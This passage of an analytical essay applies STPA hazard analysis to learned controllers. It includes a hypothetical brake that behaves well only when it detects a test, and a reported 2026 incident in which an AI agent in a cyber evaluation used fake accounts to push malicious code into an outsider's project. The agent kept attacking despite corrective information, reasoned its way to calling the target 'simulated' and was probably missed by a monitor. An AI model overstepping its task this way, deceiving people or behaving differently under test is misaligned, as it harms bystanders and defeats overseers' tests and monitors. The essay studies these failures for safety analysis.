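A component can be both a controller and a controlled process, so an analyst can use both classes. The analyst can draw the learned brake below the manager and above the wheels. The missing braking is then a Class 4 scenario for the manager's command and a Class 1 scenario for the brake's own command. The Class 1 scenario leads the analyst to ask what the policy was trained to do.

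### A brake that behaves differently in tests

So far the policy has behaved the same way everywhere. Now suppose it brakes above 1/1,001 when it detects a test and above 1/101 on ordinary roads. The car then brakes in every test of the curb encounter but never brakes for that encounter in ordinary traffic. Over 1,000 such encounters on the road, the fleet would hit about five people, although the tests suggest it would hit none.

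A policy can behave differently during testing without any intent to deceive. If the developer used a penalty of 1,000 for scenes on the test track and 100 for ordinary streets, training would reward exactly this difference. The effect on the analysis is the same with or without intent, because the evaluation feedback now depends on how the policy responds to being evaluated.

The analysis that treats the controller as opaque is the least affected. Its UCA describes a real pedestrian and a missing command, so it remains valid whatever the test results are. The separate system still slows the car on the road if it detects the situation independently, but engineers may see perfect test results and decide that they don't need it. The Handbook tells analysts to keep a UCA even when a safeguard exists, and a good test result is weaker protection than a safeguard, so they have even more reason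 to keep this one. However, this analysis never identified the cause of the missing command, and the test results now make that cause seem less likely.

With an explicit process model, the analyst loses the best way of finding the cause, because measuring where the policy begins to brake now gives 1/1,001, as the designers wanted. The policy's one additional belief, that a test is under way, is also true, and the analyst may never think to list it. The Handbook derives a process model from a controller's responsibilities, and braking doesn't require information about tests. But training can produce a policy that tracks things it doesn't need. An analyst who asked what else the policy could detect might still find the problem and require the same braking for the same risk in both settings.

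For the training process, the result depends on why the brake behaves differently in tests and on the road. If the developer used two penalties, the training records still show a penalty of 100 for ordinary streets, and a reviewer can find it without running the brake. If the penalty was 1,000 throughout and the policy learned to be cautious only on the test track, both the records and the tests would look correct. The analyst could still write the developer's UCA, "releases the brake without comparing its behavior in tests and on the road", but only by thinking of the possibility in advance.

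Of the four models, only the supervised process has a published list of causes that names this problem. Barrett and colleagues list it as deceptive alignment, although their entry assumes that the AI hides its objective strategically. The brake can mislead a manager in the same way without any strategy, so an analyst who dismissed the entry as too far-fetched for a car would miss a real hazard.

But knowing that the manager may be misled doesn't correct her belief. More tests at the curb would have shown her in the original example that the brake did not work as intended, but in the changed example each further test makes her more confident in a false conclusion. In Thomas's scheme, her decision to keep the brake in service now has a Class 2 cause, because her feedback does not show the true state of the process.

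She needs a record of ordinary trips that gives the estimated risk at each encounter and whether the car braked. If the car braked at the curb in 20 out of 20 tests but in none of 20 similar encounters on the road, she could see the difference without waiting for a collision. There would probably not have been one yet, since 20 encounters at a risk of 0.005 each give a less than 10 percent chance of at least one collision.

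## Whether the studies found goal-related hazards or started from them

The wrong penalty in the braking example was easy to trace because the example began with it. In several of the published studies, the researchers were also worried about an agent with the wrong goal before they drew a control structure. If their tables then list a wrong goal, they may not have found it through STPA.

The table below gives the answers to the three questions for each study and shows whether the wrong goal was an input or a result. The goal was an input if the analysts assumed it before the first step or took it from existing writing about misaligned AI, and a result if they wrote it down while working through the steps. The table omits Zimmermann's openpilot thesis and the image-generator study because their answers would be guesses.

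| Study | Behavior that a wrong goal could explain | Unsafe control action? | Goal named as a cause? | Requirement acts on the goal? | Input or result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Network flies too close to the lead aircraft | Yes | Yes, as training without safety constraints | Yes | Result |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Drone passes too close to a tree in calm air | Yes | No | Yes | Result, from test flights |
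| Negri | None, since the network only reports | No | No | No | No goal named |
| Lathi and Dingli | Truck brakes hard for harmless debris | Yes | No | No | No goal named |
| Pimentel and Guska | Robotaxi drives too timidly | Partly | No | No | Behavior from a real incident, no goal named |
| Kou and colleagues | Car prefers speed to safe merging | Yes, by model training | None published | None published | Type an input, this case a result |
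| Hagiwara and colleagues | Tool predicts something other than disease | Depends on the meaning of "incorrect" | No | No | No goal named |
| Rismani and colleagues (insulin) | Agent favors fast drops in glucose | Yes | Yes | Outside the scope | Result |
| Hindmarsh and colleagues | None | No | No | No | No goal named |
| Foote and colleagues | None | No | No | No | No goal named |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Agent keeps working after a stop command | Yes | Yes, as completion bias | No | Result, drafted by a language model |
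| Carlucci and colleagues | Agent writes a backdoor | Yes | No | No | No goal named |
| Qi and colleagues | Brake neglects secondary goals | Yes, by the developer | No | No | Result |
| Mylius | Agent uses file storage for its own purposes | Yes | No | No | Input |
| Barrett and colleagues | Monitoring agent puts privacy first | Yes, by the overseers | Yes | None derived | Type an input, this case a result |
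| Hong and colleagues | Chatbot sends hikers to fragile areas | Not analyzed | Not analyzed | Not analyzed | No goal named |
| Doshi and colleagues | Agent reveals private information | Yes | No | No | No goal named |

Only the study by Hobbs and colleagues has three yeses, although its diagram shows the controller as an empty box. That row is debatable, because "training that does not consider safety constraints" describes the training, and readers must infer the goal. The drone may have had a sound goal but lacked the skill to achieve it.

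### Hazards that come with the threat model

STPA can deserve credit even for results that began as inputs, because the method is meant to start from what people already fear. Hobbs and colleagues knew before they began that the wingman must not hit the lead aircraft, but this does not detract from their list of causes.

Mylius says in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that he took his hazards from an existing threat model. He claims only that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and he suggests that companies use it to complement their existing methods or to check what those methods cover. By that standard the analysis worked. He started from the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and the causes he found included a safety team delaying a shutdown under commercial pressure, which nobody could have inferred from the hazard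 alone.

An analysis of this kind can't show that STPA would reveal a goal nobody suspected. Suppose the manager of the care home already thinks that the heating controller neglects quiet residents, and she asks for an STPA. The analysts might explain well why the staff never noticed. That would be useful to her, but it wouldn't show that they would have discovered the neglect if she hadn't told them what she suspected.

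The defense is also weaker for goals than for hazards. A wrong goal is a cause, and analysts are supposed to work out causes in the fourth step, not start with them. A threat model that includes "the controller ignores quiet residents" gives analysts part of the explanation for a hazard such as "an occupied room is cold", which they would otherwise have to work out themselves. Mylius's threat model falls between supplying only a hazard and supplying its cause, because it allows for a bad goal without specifying one.

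Barrett and colleagues took only types of wrong goal, such as outer misalignment, from the alignment literature. They worked out the specific case themselves, an agent that misses a bomb threat because it protects suspects' privacy. Kou and colleagues likewise began with the complaint that ordinary STPA hides bad optimization objectives, and then listed a specific one, which favors speed over merging. Every hazard analysis relies on prompts like these, and the Handbook itself lists reasons why a controller might act unsafely. It therefore seems right to count the specific case as found even when the literature supplied the type.

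The insulin doser is the best candidate for a goal-related hazard that STPA itself uncovered, because Rismani and colleagues could find the badly designed reward by asking how the developer's control actions might be unsafe. But badly specified rewards are one of the oldest concerns about reinforcement learning, and analysts who know that may include the developer in the diagram because they already suspect the reward. The published tables list the team's conclusions but not when anyone first thought of them. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant a flawed objective in a learned system and have analysts apply STPA to it without warning them that anything was wrong.

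### An agent whose information the testers corrected

Several analyses attribute an agent's unsafe action to a flawed process model. In the coding-agent study, for example, the agent runs commands beyond its task because it misreads the scope. If such an explanation is right, correcting the agent's belief should stop the unsafe action. An incident in July 2026 gave testers a reason to try this on a very capable agent.

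To measure how well models carry out cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the real internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

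XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and it used fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer never approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

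During the run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An STPA analyst could turn this into a loss scenario where the agent attacks an outside project because it mistakes the maintainer for a simulated person, and could then add a requirement to tell the agent which people are real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) in effect tested that requirement in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task can hold only a limited amount of text, so it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The team produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet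 was real.

The team had the model resume its task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its commands. Separately, they gave the model each version and asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 resumptions at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225 per model.

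The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its rate of attack. After about four of them, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The count also includes runs in which the model only prepared a further attack, so it overstates the number of completed attacks. But a false belief would still have to explain why the model prepared to attack a person whom the summary describes as real.

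Five other models showed a similar gap between their statements and their actions, though the result depends partly on which question was asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, a clear gap remained only for Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Explanations for the gap

A controller can misinterpret accurate feedback, so a correct summary does not guarantee a correct belief. Some evidence suggests this happened. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the team also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it called the maintainer simulated increasingly often as the task went on. The false belief may have returned while Mythos 5 worked, in which case a flawed process model was still the immediate cause.

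Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the belief came back because of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach conclusions that let it finish its task. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favored "simulated". In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have intended this route, which assumes the conclusion. Less capable models from the same company gave fewer invalid arguments, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

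The bad arguments all point the same way, which is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The maintainer was real, so the only possible wrong conclusion was "simulated", whatever led the model to it. A model with a general tendency to classify situations as simulated would make the same mistakes without any motive. The two explanations would predict different conclusions on a task that the model could complete only with a real person's help, because "real" would then be the convenient conclusion.

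Another possibility is that the model's training to avoid harm carries over well to answering questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. The model would then have the right belief but not use it. An analyst would record this as a flaw in the control algorithm, since the process model contains nothing false. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning in runs where they attacked and found explicit thoughts about harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of those runs, depending on the model.

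Another problem with the replays is that the maintainer in them really was simulated. A model that noticed this would have been right to call its target fictional, and its attack would have hurt nobody. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main results for this reason. They believe the effect on Mythos 5 was small, and the original run took place on the real internet, where it was false to call the target fictional.

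### A prohibition in addition to the facts

When the team's summary included a section that told the model not to attack, in addition to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs instead of all 25. In STPA's terms, the model failed to act on information about the world (the clarifications) but mostly obeyed a command (the prohibition).

This is hard to explain if the model's only flaw was a false belief about the maintainer, because the 16 facts should have corrected that belief before the order arrived. It is easier to explain if the policy pursues its assigned task by any means that nobody has explicitly ruled out. The order may also have changed what the model believed about the rules of the exercise, so beliefs may still be part of the explanation. Lim and Neo saw a similar pattern in coding agents, where a written rule stopped two of three models completely.

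Explicit limits are therefore worth writing, but they only cover acts that somebody foresaw. The designers of a network exercise are unlikely to think of listing an unrelated software project as a forbidden target. Occasionally, Mythos 5 even took the maintainer's absence from the list as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They compared the reasons that the models gave when they held back:

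| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

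An analyst can learn more about goals from the reasons than from the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might try in an easier setting. A list of unsafe control actions would not distinguish the two models.

Opus 5.5 may not be as safe as its result of zero suggests either. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognized an alignment test and behaved accordingly. The brake that stops for pedestrians only on the test track presents the same problem. This problem affects the Mythos 5 results much less, since its reasoning included the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs.

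A flawed process model may well be part of the explanation for what Mythos 5 did, but it is not enough. An analyst who recorded only the false belief would have required the company to tell the agent who is real, and that remedy failed in all 25 runs at the highest level of clarification. It is less clear what the analyst should add. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored conclusions that help to complete tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training, and they studied only cybersecurity exercises. The safest entry would be two loss scenarios, one with a false belief and one with a policy that puts the task first, and a test to tell them apart.

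AISI changed its own practice before it had an answer. In its post on the investigation, it argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This supports Hobbs and colleagues' approach of limiting what a controller can do without explaining why it acts as it does.

If supervisors rely on an agent's own account for feedback, a false belief like this one in the agent's process model can also become an error in theirs. In a separate incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its automated monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model's reasoning presented it as acceptable.

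### Two analyses from before the incident

Mylius and Carlucci et al. both published before the incident, so their analyses offer a rough check on what analysts using STPA would have anticipated. Neither team was trying to predict the incident, and a government test differs from an AI company's daily work.

One unsafe control action in Carlucci and colleagues' table fits the event well. In it, the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. One cause they give is that the agent misreads the scope. The reasoning of Mythos 5 seemed to show this, but the replays undermined that explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues now suspect something much closer to completion bias, which the table does not link to this action. If the table had made that link, the leading hypothesis would have been in print before the event.

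Both analyses define losses from the AI developer's side, so they cover little of the harm to victims. Every loss on Mylius's list belongs to the AI company, although he notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders. On that list, an attack on a stranger's project would count only as damage to the company's reputation, finances or legal position. Carlucci and colleagues concede that this approach seems to understate the stakes, but they keep it because adding society's losses would make the analysis too diffuse.

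Both choices are defensible, but they show that an analysis that starts from a particular fear can miss other hazards. The two teams worried about an agent that harms its own company, and their lists of losses did not include harm to outsiders. They therefore missed the hazard of an agent harming an outsider to finish its assigned work, and modeling the controller in more detail would not have added that loss.

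### Unlike studies and missing checks

The studies in the table differ in much more than how they model the learned component. They cover systems with different hazards, such as a drone in a forest and a research agent in an AI company, and their analysts had different interests. Teams that include developers in the diagram probably do so because they already care about training. If these teams identify more wrong objectives, the diagram may have led them to do so, or they may have been looking for such objectives anyway.

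Some of the "no" answers may only mean that the relevant entry is unpublished, since Kou and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Mylius all publish causes for only some of their unsafe control actions. A company may hold a complete analysis that would change several of these answers to "yes".

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft their loss scenarios, and Hong and colleagues used one to help list hazards. These models are trained on text that almost certainly includes papers about misaligned AI. If "completion bias" appears in a model's output, it may be a familiar worry repeated from that text rather than a hazard derived from the control structure. An entry that the table's last column counts as a result could therefore be an input from the language model. Human analysts are also influenced by what they have read, but a colleague can at least ask them where an idea came from.

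Carlucci and colleagues regard differences between analysts as a standard property of qualitative methods, not a flaw. They add that methods like STPA are designed to make analysts' judgments open to audit rather than remove them. This is a fair defense of any one analysis, but auditing how one team reached its answer can't show how many other teams would have reached the same one.

No study in the table had separate teams analyze the same learned system. The closest are the studies by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues, which both examined an agent inside an AI company. But the later team knew the earlier work, so the results are not independent. Qi and colleagues compared two analyses of emergency brakes, but only one of the brakes was learned.

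None of the studies checked its results against later incidents either. Mylius cites a 2021 pilot at Google that comes closest to such a check. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. According to the published account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This conclusion is encouraging for STPA in general, but it was a judgment made in hindsight, and the pilot did not test whether analysts can find a learned goal. Pimentel and Guska instead started from a blackout that had already happened.

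Analysts could use replays like AISI's to check a loss scenario for a software agent without waiting for an incident. AISI needed 225 simulated runs per model to test one false belief, which is modest work for a company that runs its agents all day.
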